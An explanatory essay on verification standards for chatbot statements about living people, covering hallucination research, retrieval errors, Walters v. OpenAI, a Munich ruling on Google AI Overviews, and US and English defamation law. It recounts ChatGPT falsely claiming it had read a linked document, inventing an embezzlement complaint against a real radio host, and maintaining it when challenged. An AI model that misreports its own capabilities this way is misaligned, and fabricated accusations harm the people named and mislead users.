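# What standards should govern language model statements about living people

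## How language models come to make claims about living people

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting a likely next word, or piece of a word, from the words so far. It adds that word and repeats until the answer is complete. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on these models, and so do the AI summaries that Google places above its search results. People use them to look up politicians and actors, but also landlords, job applicants and new neighbours. Some answers falsely accuse living people of something serious, and a few of those people have sued.

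Language models have a very large audience. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, counted 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users a month later, up 350 million in a year, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). Google's search summaries, called AI Overviews, also reach people who never open a chatbot. They had more than 2.5 billion monthly users in June, according to EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users* (2026). The three totals overlap and cover different periods, so they cannot be added up.

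A statement about a living person should pass some check before a model makes it, and the right check depends on where such statements come from.

### Answering from training

If a user asks a chatbot "Who is X?" and it does not search the web, the model can rely only on its training. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous amount of text and adjust its internal numbers until it predicts the next word well. The model ends up with statistical patterns rather than a separate record for each person. These patterns are strong for a person who appears in thousands of documents and very weak for a dentist who appears in two.

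OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains why models hallucinate, or generate plausible false statements, where patterns are weak. Pretraining text doesn't label statements as true or false, so the model is trained only on examples of fluent language. Spelling errors disappear as models grow because spelling follows regular patterns, but birthdays follow none. OpenAI compares the problem to working out a pet's birthday from its photograph, which no algorithm could do reliably. Much of what people want to know about a private individual, such as where she trained or why she left her last job, is similarly unpredictable. When the researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the birthday of one of them, Adam Tauman Kalai, it gave three different dates, all wrong. It also gave three wrong titles for Kalai's doctoral dissertation.

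Developers then train the model further, in part to teach it abstention, which means saying that it does not know or declining to answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a circuit in one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, that is active by default and leads the model to state that it lacks the information to answer. A familiar name, such as that of the basketball player Michael Jordan, activates a competing "known entity" signal, which switches off the circuit and lets the model answer. The model did not recognize the name Michael Batkin, so the circuit stayed on and the model declined to answer. When the researchers forced the "known entity" signal on, the model quite consistently claimed that Batkin plays chess.

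The same failure happens without any tampering. A name can be familiar enough to stop the model from refusing to answer, even though it has learned nothing else about the person, and the model then makes up something plausible. Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and the model it studied is old. Still, the mechanism suggests that the people most at risk may be those the model knows slightly, such as a local councillor or someone whose name appeared once in a court report, rather than those it doesn't know at all.

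False familiarity persists in newer models. In October 2026, Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, instructed three commercial models not to guess and tested them on 995 people with heavily read Wikipedia articles and on made-up names. The models recognised 93 to 99% of the famous people, but also claimed to recognise 5 to 20% of the made-up names as specific people. Some of those names may belong to real but obscure people, so not every claim was necessarily invented, but the models had little basis for any of them.

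The claims a user gets also depend on which model they ask. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) scores names by giving 36 models the same request and telling each to reply "unknown" if it does not recognise the name. In the paper's example, a score of 0.12 means that about four of the 36 gave a specific, correct fact, while the rest declined or made something up.

### Answering with retrieval

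Many chatbots can now look things up before they answer, which is called retrieval. The software turns the user's question into search queries, collects the resulting pages, and copies passages from them into the model's prompt, the text that the model continues. The model then writes its answer by prediction, as before, usually with links to the pages. The model no longer needs to have learned the correct answer in training, because the prompt may contain it, and that answer may be more recent than anything the model was trained on.

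Retrieval, however, is reliable only if the search finds pages about the right person, the pages are correct, and the model sticks to them. The system *mimeo* (2026), which gathers an expert's published work from the web, addresses the first condition in a separate step before everything else. It uses one search and one model call to establish whether several notable people share the name, because an unnoticed mix-up between, say, an economist and a basketball coach would spoil every later step. If the name is ambiguous, the program asks the user to choose, or stops.

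### Five ways to be wrong

All the examples use an invented person, Maren Oldcastle, a physiotherapist with a practice in a small town. A prospective patient asks a chatbot about her.

The simplest error is invention. The chatbot answers that the licensing board suspended Oldcastle in 2019 for billing insurers for treatments she never gave. None of this happened, and the claim appears in no document. The sentence resembles many true sentences about other practitioners. The chatbot generated the date and the board the same way it generated the accusation, so these details are not evidence that the accusation is true. The law firm Benesch, in *When ChatGPT Lies* (2026), found this pattern across the lawsuits it reviewed, where the chatbot's accusation either had no traceable source or cited one that did not exist.

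Conflation means attributing to one person or company facts that belong to another. For example, another Maren Oldcastle, two states away, went to prison for tax fraud, and the chatbot attributes that conviction to the physiotherapist. This is harder to catch than invention because a user who searches for the conviction will find a real one. Wang and Song produced a mild version in an experiment. They gave models short texts about ordinary people who shared celebrities' names, and asked for each person's occupation as far as the text revealed it. The texts mentioned only things like long walks and a vegetable garden. One model, GPT-5.6 Luna, supplied the celebrity's occupation in 17% of cases; the other two never did. Adding a one-sentence reminder that the person might only share a famous name reduced Luna's rate to zero. Of all the unsupported details that Luna supplied about occupation,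 age and country, 98.6% were correct for the celebrity, so a fact-checker using a reference book would have passed nearly all of them.

A model can confuse two people even when their names differ. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote short biographies that fitted two similar scientists, then added one fact that ruled one of them out. Across 2,925 questions with web search switched off, the eight model configurations chose the wrong scientist between 2.5% and 37% of the time. In many of these cases, the model got the deciding fact right when asked about it separately. The researchers attribute the errors to associations that are frequent in the training text, which can outweigh a detail in the question. For example, a model may answer "Einstein" to a description of a physicist who did *not* formulate special relativity. If that is right,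 models will tend to mistake the less-documented of two similar people for the better-documented one.

The third error is misreading a source. The local paper reports that Oldcastle testified for the prosecution in a fraud trial. The chatbot states that she stood trial for fraud, and its link to the paper makes the claim look checked. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters checked four chatbots' answers to news questions for mismatches like this. They found serious sourcing problems in 31% of answers, which included missing sources as well as sources that did not support the claim. The answers came from free versions of the products in mid-2025, so the figure is a poor guide to current models.

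A model can also summarise its source accurately and still repeat something false. An angry former patient falsely claims on a blog that Oldcastle steals painkillers, and the chatbot finds the post and summarises it faithfully. Satire causes a similar problem. In the EBU and BBC study, Gemini was asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute and offered a comedy segment from French public radio as evidence, without indicating that it was comedy. The accompanying link led to a British newspaper's video that contained none of the material.

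Finally, a statement can be out of date. Suppose prosecutors charge Oldcastle in March and drop the case in June, but in September the chatbot says she is awaiting trial. The model's training data may end before June, or a search may find the report of the charge and miss the shorter one about the case being dropped. The EBU (2025) found major accuracy problems, including outdated information, in 20% of answers. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, also found chatbots presenting old information as current. Full Fact questioned leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, though mostly about civic matters such as voter ID.

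No single check catches all five errors. Requiring a source stops the invented suspension but not the claim taken from the blog. Comparing the answer with the newspaper report reveals the misreading, but it doesn't reveal that the report is about a different Maren Oldcastle unless someone also compares towns and occupations. Finding out that the charge was dropped takes a second search for later events.

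### Why a false answer is not like a false article

A chatbot writes a new answer for each user in a private conversation, and ordinarily nobody else reads the answer before the user does, so Oldcastle will probably never learn why the patient went elsewhere. An editor has usually read a newspaper article before it is published, and every reader sees the same words. The person it describes can find the article, show it to a lawyer and ask for a correction.

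A person who hears what a chatbot said about her and asks it herself may get a different answer, as when a model gave three different birthdays for Kalai. Over ten weeks, Full Fact saw a handful of clear inconsistencies, including one model that abandoned a coherent answer. One accurate answer is therefore weak evidence that the next will be accurate.

The user is often in no better position to notice. Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, according to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026), so a user may never read the linked report that Oldcastle was a witness.

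Language models answer so many questions that even a low error rate could produce many false accusations, though each answer reaches a single reader, who may not believe it. Suppose one in a hundred of OpenAI's weekly users asks one question a week about a private person, and one answer in a thousand contains a false accusation. At these made-up rates, OpenAI's models would make 12,000 false accusations a week.

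### The legal terms

Defamation is a false statement of fact about an identifiable person, communicated to someone else, that harms the person's reputation. This communication is called publication, and telling one person other than the subject is enough. Benesch considers it an open question how this applies to a chatbot that writes only when a user prompts it.

In most cases the injured person must also show that the speaker was at fault. Negligence means failing to take the care that a reasonable speaker would have taken. A reporter who printed the blogger's story about the painkillers without making any calls would probably be negligent. Actual malice, a term of US law, is harder to prove. It means knowing that the statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is, and it doesn't require spite. The reporter would be acting with actual malice if he or she read a police letter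 that cleared Oldcastle and printed the story anyway. US law requires proof of actual malice from public figures, who are people prominent enough, in general or on one issue, to fall under this stricter rule.

### Three candidate standards

A verification standard is a rule about what evidence a speaker needs before stating a claim as fact. Three standards already in use could apply to language models.

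The defamation-grade standard requires enough care that the speaker would not be legally at fault if the claim proved false and damaging. The encyclopedia-grade standard, which comes from Wikipedia, requires leaving out any contentious claim that cannot be traced to a reliable published source. A contentious claim is one that people dispute or are likely to dispute, such as an accusation of crime. The confirmation standard is the newsroom rule that reporters must confirm a fact with someone in a position to know before they report it. A Wikipedia editor would delete the blog's claim about the painkillers because a stranger's blog is not a reliable source, while a reporter would call the police, the licensing board and Oldcastle.

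It is harder to say what a lawyer would do, because courts apply defamation law after a statement has done harm, when they decide whether the speaker took enough care. Editors and reporters apply their rules before publication, when nobody yet knows whether the claim is false or whom it will hurt. To turn defamation law into a rule for a model, a developer therefore has to guess what a judge or jury will later consider reasonable, and there are few precedents for the technology.

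The difference in timing also changes which statements get through. If the blogger was right about the painkillers, Oldcastle would have no claim for defamation, however careless the speaker had been, but Wikipedia's editors would still have left the accusation out because it had no source. A false accusation in a respected newspaper can satisfy Wikipedia's rule, and the person it injures may also lose in court if the speaker reasonably relied on that newspaper. A wrong birthday damages nobody's reputation, so it isn't defamation, though a newsroom would want it right. Unlike judging afterwards, checking beforehand holds back every true statement for which the evidence could not be found in time.

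## Whether a chatbot's answer counts as a published statement of fact

A verification standard applies only to statements that somebody is responsible for, so a company could avoid all three candidate standards by showing that its chatbot's answers are not statements or that somebody else is responsible for them. The case for this is that the output is a series of probable words rather than a report of fact, that the company warns users it may be wrong, that the user asked for it, and that nobody at the company wrote it or knew about it before the user read it.

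Each claim is broadly true, but that is not enough to show that a false accusation of embezzlement is not an accusation. OpenAI drew on all four claims in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a suit in the US state of Georgia. *Court Lets First AI Libel Case Go Forward*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, described the suit as the first of its kind.

### Walters v. OpenAI

Mark Walters hosts two nationally syndicated radio shows about gun rights. His friend Frederick Riehl edits AmmoLand.com, a gun-rights news site, and in 2023 also sat on the board of the Second Amendment Foundation, an advocacy group. On May 3, 2023, the foundation sued Robert Ferguson, the attorney general of Washington State, over his office's investigation of the group. Riehl had seen the press release and asked ChatGPT to summarize the complaint. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024)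 reconstructs the exchange from the chat logs and Riehl's testimony.

Riehl first pasted in sections of the complaint, and ChatGPT summarised them accurately. He then started a new chat and gave it only a link. The version he was using, GPT-3.5 Turbo, could not open links and had little information about events after 2021. It first replied that it had no internet access. When Riehl entered the link again, ChatGPT apologised, claimed to have reviewed the document, and described a lawsuit accusing the foundation's treasurer and chief financial officer of embezzlement. Riehl then asked whether it could read the link. ChatGPT answered yes, repeated the accusation and named the defendant as Mark Walters.

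Walters had never held either post, and the foundation had not sued him. ChatGPT still supplied more detail when Riehl asked for it. *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (Walters, 2025) lists allegations of personal spending from the foundation's funds and manipulated bank statements, along with the complete text of a complaint in *Gottlieb v. Walters*, a case that does not exist. Riehl looked up the case number and found an unrelated case. He phoned Alan Gottlieb, the foundation's head and the supposed plaintiff, who told him that none of it had happened. When Riehl objected that the answer had nothing to do with his document, ChatGPT again described the document as a genuine complaint against Walters.

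Riehl never published the accusation. The next day he and Walters each entered the same requests, but neither could get ChatGPT to repeat it.

OpenAI had warned Riehl many times. A line directly below the text box read "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". He accepted the terms of use when he opened his account and again when he bought a subscription on the day of the chat. Those terms included a similar warning and advised users to check the output. He had also seen ChatGPT give what he called "flat-out fictional" answers before.

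OpenAI first asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing among other things that ChatGPT's output is not publication, according to the law firm Haynes Boone in *Defamation in the AI Age*. Judge Tracie Cason refused in January 2024. The Superior Court of Gwinnett County's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* is one paragraph long and gives no reasons, so nobody can cite it to show that a chatbot's answer is publication. After the parties had gathered evidence, OpenAI asked for summary judgment, a decision without trial when the undisputed facts allow only one outcome. Cason granted it on May 19, 2025, for three reasons, each enough to end the case.

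Judge Cason held that the answer had no defamatory meaning because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position, who knew that ChatGPT produces made-up information and had seen the warnings, would not have taken it as "actual facts" about Walters without trying to verify it. AEI, a US think tank, reported that Cason also considered the warnings in the chat itself. Those warnings were that ChatGPT could not open the link and had no information about the period when the foundation filed its complaint.

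Cason also found no negligence, because Walters had offered no evidence of the procedures a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have used. His lawyer argued, according to the ABA Journal, that a prudent person would not release a system that makes up false statements about people. Cason answered that this would make a developer liable for every mistake, no matter how much care it took, which is strict liability rather than negligence. Cason also classed Walters as a public figure and found no actual malice, because OpenAI's expert had testified, without contradiction, that the company had worked hard to reduce hallucinations.

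The remaining issue was damages. Walters had conceded in his testimony that the episode had not harmed him, and he could not claim punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction.

Few readers were less likely to be misled than Riehl. He had the real complaint, he knew Walters, and he could phone the man who was supposedly suing. Yet he testified that he at one point suspected ChatGPT had found another lawsuit against Walters in non-public files. OpenAI mentioned this testimony in a footnote and replied that no reasonable user could have thought so. A prospective patient asking about Maren Oldcastle has no court papers to compare with the answer and no mutual friend to call. A ruling about a reader in Riehl's position settles little about that patient, and because it comes from a trial court, it does not bind other courts.

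*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, is scathing about the suit and so draws only limited lessons from it. One lesson, though, is that if OpenAI's disclaimers are enough to defeat liability, no suit of this kind can succeed.

### What a warning can do

OpenAI's argument has some precedent. US courts give weight to cautionary wording, and OpenAI cited decisions in which phrases such as "we believe" and "we do not know" kept a statement from being defamatory. But a writer who hedges this way tells readers how far to trust a particular claim. The disclaimer under ChatGPT's text box appeared with every answer, including the accurate summary of the Ferguson complaint that Riehl received. It describes the product in general, so a reader can't use it to tell the true answer from the false one.

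A law clinic at New York University filed a brief that supported neither side. Musser, Wang and Karr (2024), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Technology Law and Policy Clinic*, argued that a disclaimer should be considered as part of the context but should not be decisive. They cited *Harcrow v. Struhar*, a Georgia case in which the court held that an accusation stood even though the defendant had written "I'm not saying" that the plaintiffs were responsible for an atrocious act. They also borrowed an analogy from the law professor Eugene Volokh. A newspaper that reports that John Smith is a child molester can't protect itself with a front-page warning that it sometimes publishes inaccurate information.

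The context also includes what the company tells the public. OpenAI was promoting GPT-4 for its "greater accuracy" and had launched a search product. The rest of the chat matters too. Musser and colleagues conceded that if ChatGPT had stuck to its first reply, that it could not read the document, a reasonable user might have treated anything that followed as fantasy. But two messages later, ChatGPT claimed that it could read the document. Cason still counted the first reply in OpenAI's favour.

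Walters argued that OpenAI's warnings counted against it, because a company that constantly tells users its product makes things up knows that it is circulating falsehoods. He compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who begins with "I don't know if this is true or not, but". The comparison works well against the disclaimer, since people still take such a gossip to be saying something about the person. The argument is weaker as proof of actual malice, which concerns the particular statement. OpenAI knew that some answers would be false, but nobody there knew that this one was.

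Whether a general warning protects a company remains an open question in the United States, and a Delaware court has declined to settle it at the pleading stage, before the parties have gathered evidence. The wording of the answer probably matters more than the warning beneath it. If the chatbot tells the patient that it found no record of disciplinary action against Oldcastle, it makes no accusation. If it says that the board suspended Oldcastle in 2019, a line about possible mistakes does not remove the accusation. An answer that Oldcastle "may have been suspended, though this could be wrong" is not much better, because the patient will probably find another physiotherapist either way.

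### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

German judges have dealt more directly with whose statement an AI answer is. In LG München I (2026), decided on May 28, the Regional Court of Munich I considered two Google AI Overviews about a Munich publishing house, which runs the online shop Verlagshaus24, and its subsidiary GeraMond, which publishes books and magazines.

When a user typed the shop's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding *Betrugsmasche* ("scam"). In January 2026, a search for both terms produced an overview that began with "Yes" and the statement that Verlagshaus24 "is known for dubious business practices", as translated in PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*. A second search six days later produced a similar text. Together, the overviews described subscription traps, bills based on phone calls that never took place, and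 frequent name changes by the firm to cover its tracks. Each included a section advising readers how to respond.

The overviews had conflated information about the publishers with information about unrelated firms. Both cited a law firm's article that warned about another business and did not mention the publishers.

Google argued that it had only displayed other people's information, as a search engine does. German law distinguishes between a party that causes an infringement directly and one that merely contributes to it, and Germany's highest civil court had placed search engines in the second group, which is treated more leniently. Search engines have to act only once somebody points out an obvious violation, because nobody could use the web without them and they have no contact with the people who wrote the pages they list.

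The Munich judges held that neither reason applies to an overview, because people don't need one to find pages, and Google can check its own summary against the source pages without contacting any author. The overviews had answered the query in their own words and under their own headings, and they contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Only Google could influence the AI and its algorithms. The judges therefore treated the text as Google's own content and held Google directly liable for it. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considered the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability very unusual.

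The court also reasoned that the publishers could not have sued the owners of the linked pages, who had never accused them of anything. So if Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would have to answer for a false claim that took some work to disprove.

Google's lawyers argued that users can follow the links and know not to trust AI blindly. The judges accepted that this might be true but still held Google liable. They reasoned that a newspaper is liable for a false headline even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the front page, and that an overview is just as self-contained. They added that an overview would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it if users had to check every link. The court also noted that the overviews contained no hint that they might be unreliable, whereas Riehl had such a hint on his screen throughout. The Munich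 court therefore rejected the argument that users can check the links, without quite deciding how a prominent warning would have affected Google's liability.

### Probability, prompting and authorship

The Munich judgment also helps with the other three claims. Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI* describes OpenAI's suggestion in that case that its outputs can never really be statements of fact because they are "probabilistic". But defamation depends on how a reader would understand a sentence, not on how it was produced. If somebody drew names and crimes from a hat and posted the results to the neighbours as news, the neighbours would still have received accusations. OpenAI's own brief framed the test as whether a reader could reasonably take the words as describing actual facts, and LG München I looked for the meaning that an unprejudiced and sensible audience would find, whatever the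 speaker intended. Under either test, the words of a machine without intentions can be read as statements of fact as easily as a person's can.

Random variation in a chatbot's answers makes such statements harder to prove. Google disputed that the two overviews had appeared, and the publishers had to rely on copies attached to emails and a printout of a later search. Riehl kept his chat log, but a person who only hears that a chatbot called her a fraud may have no evidence.

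An answer to a question is still a statement, even though the user prompted it. A former employer who tells a caller that Oldcastle stole from the till has defamed her, if it's false, even though the caller asked. Prompting matters more when the user keeps pressing for an answer that the model has already declined to give. OpenAI stressed that Riehl kept pushing, but he only entered a link and asked whether ChatGPT could read it. The Munich query is an even weaker case for blaming the user, since Google itself had suggested the word "scam". But if Oldcastle asks the question herself and nobody else sees the answer, there is no publication.

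The claim that nobody wrote the text hurt Google. Some of the overviews' wording, including the line about dubious business practices, was opinion under German law, which is normally broadly protected. The judges gave it less protection here, partly because it rested on false facts and partly because an algorithm's output expresses no person's conviction. They saw the overviews mainly as a business activity. A company that tells a court that no person holds the view in its product's output may therefore give up its best free speech argument.

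In the United States, the same claim is about fault. OpenAI pointed out that nobody on its staff knew of the answer before Riehl saw it. That is a good reason to doubt that OpenAI lied, but the answer is still OpenAI's.

The Munich court came close to setting its own verification standard. It required Google to prove claims that would damage the publishers' business. Google produced critical customer reviews, but the judges replied that anonymous reviews prove nothing and that Google hadn't shown that it or its AI had checked the claims. The publishers had to disprove less damaging claims. They failed to stop the statement that they worked with a particular debt collector because they hadn't shown it was false.

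The ruling offers limited support, partly because the plaintiffs were companies rather than individuals. The court granted an interim injunction, backed by fines of up to €250,000 per violation. Such an order does not require fault, so the judges did not consider whether Google had been careless. Walters sought damages, which required him to prove that OpenAI was at fault, so the two outcomes are compatible. The judges also did not decide whether Google's duty to check begins only once it has received notice, because the publishers had complained twice.

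The judgment was not yet final in June, when Google told Xpert.Digital (2026) that it intended to appeal. The Regional Court of Berlin II decided another AI search case days after the Munich judgment. In *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the law firm Grünecker treated both decisions as signs of an emerging debate.

An American case with similar facts is less advanced. Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, noticed in late 2024 that customers were cancelling contracts. Some said they had read in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*. No government had ever sued it. The attorney general had sued several other solar companies, so this looks like conflation again. Wolf River and four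 of its officers, whom some of the overviews named, sued Google in a state court in March 2025. Google moved the case to federal court, where a judge set a pretrial conference for July 23, according to Mealey's *Google Removes Defamation Action Targeting AI Overview* (2025). Unlike Walters, the plaintiffs allege that readers believed the answer and acted on it. If they can prove that, Google will find it much harder to use two of the three grounds that defeated Walters.

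### Section 230

American companies have another way to argue that a statement belongs to somebody else. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that "another information content provider" supplied. If an angry patient posts a lie about Oldcastle on a review site, Oldcastle can sue the patient but not the site. The site generally keeps its immunity however careless it was, even after she has proved to it that the review is false.

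For generated text, the most important word in the statute is "another". Anyone even partly responsible for creating or developing the information counts as a content provider.

The argument for immunity is that a model recombines training text that other people wrote, in response to a user's prompt, and no employee chooses the result. Courts have protected automated editing before. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a man found that Google's preview of a legal document joined the end of one entry, about indecency with a child, to the start of the next, which contained his name. He had nothing to do with the child case. A federal appeals court held Google immune because its software had only shortened and displayed what somebody else had written.

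An AI Overview that made the same mistake would instead write a new sentence saying that O'Kroley had committed indecency with a child, and no page on the web would contain that sentence. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), another appeals court held that a site loses its immunity if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. A model that invents an accusation contributes everything that makes it unlawful. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested from the bench in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023 that text written by AI goes beyond picking or digesting other people's content, but the Supreme Court decided that case without interpreting Section 230.

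The argument against immunity seems stronger for most of what chatbots get wrong. One sign is that OpenAI did not cite Section 230 in its summary-judgment brief against Walters, even though a successful claim of immunity would have ended the case. The answer could still vary with the kind of error. An invented suspension or a conflated conviction has no outside author. A chatbot that quotes the blogger's lie about the painkillers word for word looks much more like a search engine, and a faithful paraphrase falls somewhere between. If courts based immunity on this difference, a company would get the most protection for repeating a bad source accurately, which Wikipedia's rule forbids.

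European law gives a comparable privilege to services that host or list other people's content, but the Munich judges denied it to Google because the overviews were Google's own content. They also found that the EU's AI Act did not help the publishers. The Act lets people complain to a regulator but leaves court claims to other laws.

### Summaries, fiction and citations that fail

A false summary of a document can also be a false statement about a person named in it. Suppose the patient uploads the newspaper report of the fraud trial and asks for a summary, and the chatbot answers that Oldcastle stood trial. This is a false statement about Oldcastle, even though the patient has the report and could check it. OpenAI argued that Riehl could likewise check the complaint, but people ask for summaries so that they don't have to read the document, and most of them, unlike Riehl, don't already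 know what it contains.

It is different if the user uploads an anonymous letter that accuses Oldcastle of theft, and the chatbot summarises it correctly. The summary tells the user nothing about her that wasn't already in the letter. The chatbot can truthfully say "the letter accuses her of theft" whether or not she stole anything, but if it says "she stole from patients", it is making the accusation itself. A summary should therefore be checked against the document, provided the model keeps attributing the claims to it. Such a summary is also one of the better candidates for Section 230 protection, because the accusation came from somebody else.

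Requested fiction makes no factual claim, at least to the person who requested it. A user who asks for a comic story in which Oldcastle robs a bank does not believe afterwards that she did. Labelling a text as fiction works as a disclaimer because it changes what the text means. Volokh, quoted by Musser and colleagues, thinks that a label describing something as fiction, parody or a hypothetical may well rule out liability. Walters accepted in his brief that the law can protect satire and fiction that readers recognise as such.

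The protection depends on readers seeing the label. If the user asks for a realistic news report of Oldcastle's arrest and forwards it to her neighbours, they receive an accusation. The user is then the obvious person to sue, having sent it knowing it was false. A developer can still reasonably treat the two requests differently. The bank robbery story needs no evidence, but the fake news report has little use except to be mistaken for a real one. A note inside the text marking it as fiction would remain in some forwarded copies.

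When a chatbot makes a false claim about a person and cites a source that doesn't support it, it also makes a false statement about the source, which gives readers a reason to believe the claim. If anything, this makes the error more serious, though it is sometimes treated as milder because users can follow the link and check. The Munich overviews cited the law firm's article in this way. Wolf River's complaint, quoted in Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models*, alleges that Google cited numerous sources, none of which reported any such lawsuit. Most users don't click on links, so they will see the citation but not the page. Those who do click will find nothing there about the accusation, but they still won't know whether the chatbot made it up or linked to the wrong page.

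## Fault: how much care defamation law demands

At least in the United States, a person falsely accused by a chatbot usually has to prove that the company was at fault, even if a court treats the accusation as the company's own statement. How much care the defamation-grade standard demands therefore depends on the level of fault the law requires, which differs between countries and, within the United States, between public figures and everyone else.

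### Three levels of fault

Under strict liability, a speaker owes damages for a false and damaging statement, however careful they were. Suppose a newspaper phones a licensing board to check that the board suspended Maren Oldcastle, and a clerk reading from the wrong file says yes. If the paper prints the story, it owes Oldcastle damages under this rule. Under a negligence rule it probably doesn't, because a careful reporter would have made the same call and believed the answer. If Oldcastle had to prove actual malice, the paper could have skipped the call and still won, as long as nobody there seriously doubted the story.

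Strict liability was the traditional rule for libel in England and America. The US Supreme Court ended it for statements about the conduct of public officials in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). The Times had printed an advertisement by supporters of Martin Luther King that got several details wrong, including the number of times the police had arrested King. L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner who supervised the police in Montgomery, Alabama, sued, and a jury awarded him $500,000, although the advertisement never named him. The Supreme Court threw out the award and required officials to prove actual malice. It reasoned that critics who must guarantee the truth of everything they say about officials will also hold back true criticism. Three years later it extended the rule to other public figures.

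Stories in the Times's own files contradicted the advertisement, but nobody had checked the advertisement against them. The Court considered this negligence at most. By the same reasoning, a developer does not know that an answer is false merely because the truth was somewhere in the training text.

*St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968) defined "recklessly". A Louisiana political candidate read on television a union member's accusation that a deputy sheriff took money from a union boss. The candidate had checked nothing, but he won because the Court required evidence that a speaker actually had serious doubts, and a failure to investigate doesn't prove doubt. The justices conceded that this test could reward ignorance, but added that a speaker can't rely on simply professing good faith if he invented the story, took it from an unverified anonymous call, or repeated something wildly improbable.

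For private people, the main case is *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), in which a magazine had falsely called a Chicago lawyer a communist. The Court let each state choose the level of fault for private plaintiffs, as long as it did not impose strict liability, and most states chose negligence. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, notes that the rule covers only statements on matters of public concern and that the person must prove actual injury.

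Many questions to chatbots concern only the user and the person named. The closest precedent for answers to such questions is *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985). A credit agency told five customers that a building contractor had filed for bankruptcy, because a student it paid to read court filings had confused the company with one of the company's former employees. The Supreme Court let the contractor keep its damages without proof of actual malice, since the report was of purely private concern. The Court has never clearly decided whether states may return to strict liability for such statements. A chatbot answer that confuses a local tradesman with someone else, written for the one customer who asked, looks much more like that credit report than like an article in the Times.

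These rules look stable for now. According to Techdirt's *actual malice* page, the Supreme Court declined in mid-2026 to hear the lawyer Alan Dershowitz's appeal against the broadcaster CNN, a case that might have let it reconsider *Sullivan*.

### English law starts from the other end

In England, a defamation claimant does not have to prove that the statement was false or that anyone was careless. Under the Defamation Act 2013, the claimant must show that the statement caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to their reputation. The speaker then has to prove that the statement was substantially true or establish another defence.

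The classic English case, *Hulton v Jones* (1910), resembles a language model hallucination. A newspaper published a humorous sketch about a churchwarden named Artemus Jones who was enjoying himself in Dieppe with a woman who was not his wife. The writer said he had made up the name, but a real barrister called Artemus Jones sued, and some of his acquaintances testified that they had thought the sketch was about him. The House of Lords upheld his damages, since it was no defence that nobody at the paper had meant him.

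Under English law, a publisher can escape liability for a false statement on a matter of public interest if it reasonably believed that publishing it was in the public interest. Courts look at what the publisher did to check the story, often including whether it asked the person for comment. This defence fits a chatbot badly, because nobody at the company has any belief about a sentence the model has just written. Linking to a newspaper wouldn't help much either, since English law generally treats repeating an accusation as making it.

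A company's best argument in England may be that one answer to one reader did no serious harm. That might work if the reader was just curious about a neighbour, but it would probably be much weaker if the reader was about to hire the person.

### Is it negligent to release a model that makes things up?

Negligence is a better standard for chatbots than actual malice because it concerns a company's conduct. A court can examine how the company designed, tested and released a model even if nobody there knew about the particular sentence the model wrote.

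The judge in *Walters* refused to treat releasing an error-prone model as negligent in itself, because that would amount to strict liability (Loeb & Loeb, *Walters v. OpenAI LLC*, 2025). That seems right, but a plaintiff could still make the narrower claim that the company omitted a specific precaution it should have taken.

Volokh develops this claim by analogy to the law on badly designed products in The Volokh Conspiracy's *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*. In many of those cases, the injured person must identify a reasonable, safer alternative design. Someone defamed by a chatbot would likewise identify a check that the developer could have built in. According to Jotwell, some private people could win this way even if nobody had told the company about the false statement beforehand.

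Judge Learned Hand gave a well-known formula for such cases in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of that harm. The made-up rates used earlier for OpenAI gave 12 million questions a week about private people and 12,000 false accusations. Suppose a second check costs one cent per answer and stops half of the accusations. It then costs $120,000 a week and prevents 6,000 accusations, or $20 for each. If more than one in 50 of those accusations would have cost its subject $1,000 in lost business, the company should have paid for the check.

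The money is probably the smaller part of the burden. If the same check also blocks one correct answer in a hundred, users lose about 120,000 correct answers a week, or 20 for every accusation prevented. Some of those answers would have been accurate warnings, such as one telling a patient about a real suspension. In a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh also worries that juries will side with an injured individual against a large corporation and call even the best possible design unreasonable because it let a false statement through. A company that expects this may withdraw useful features.

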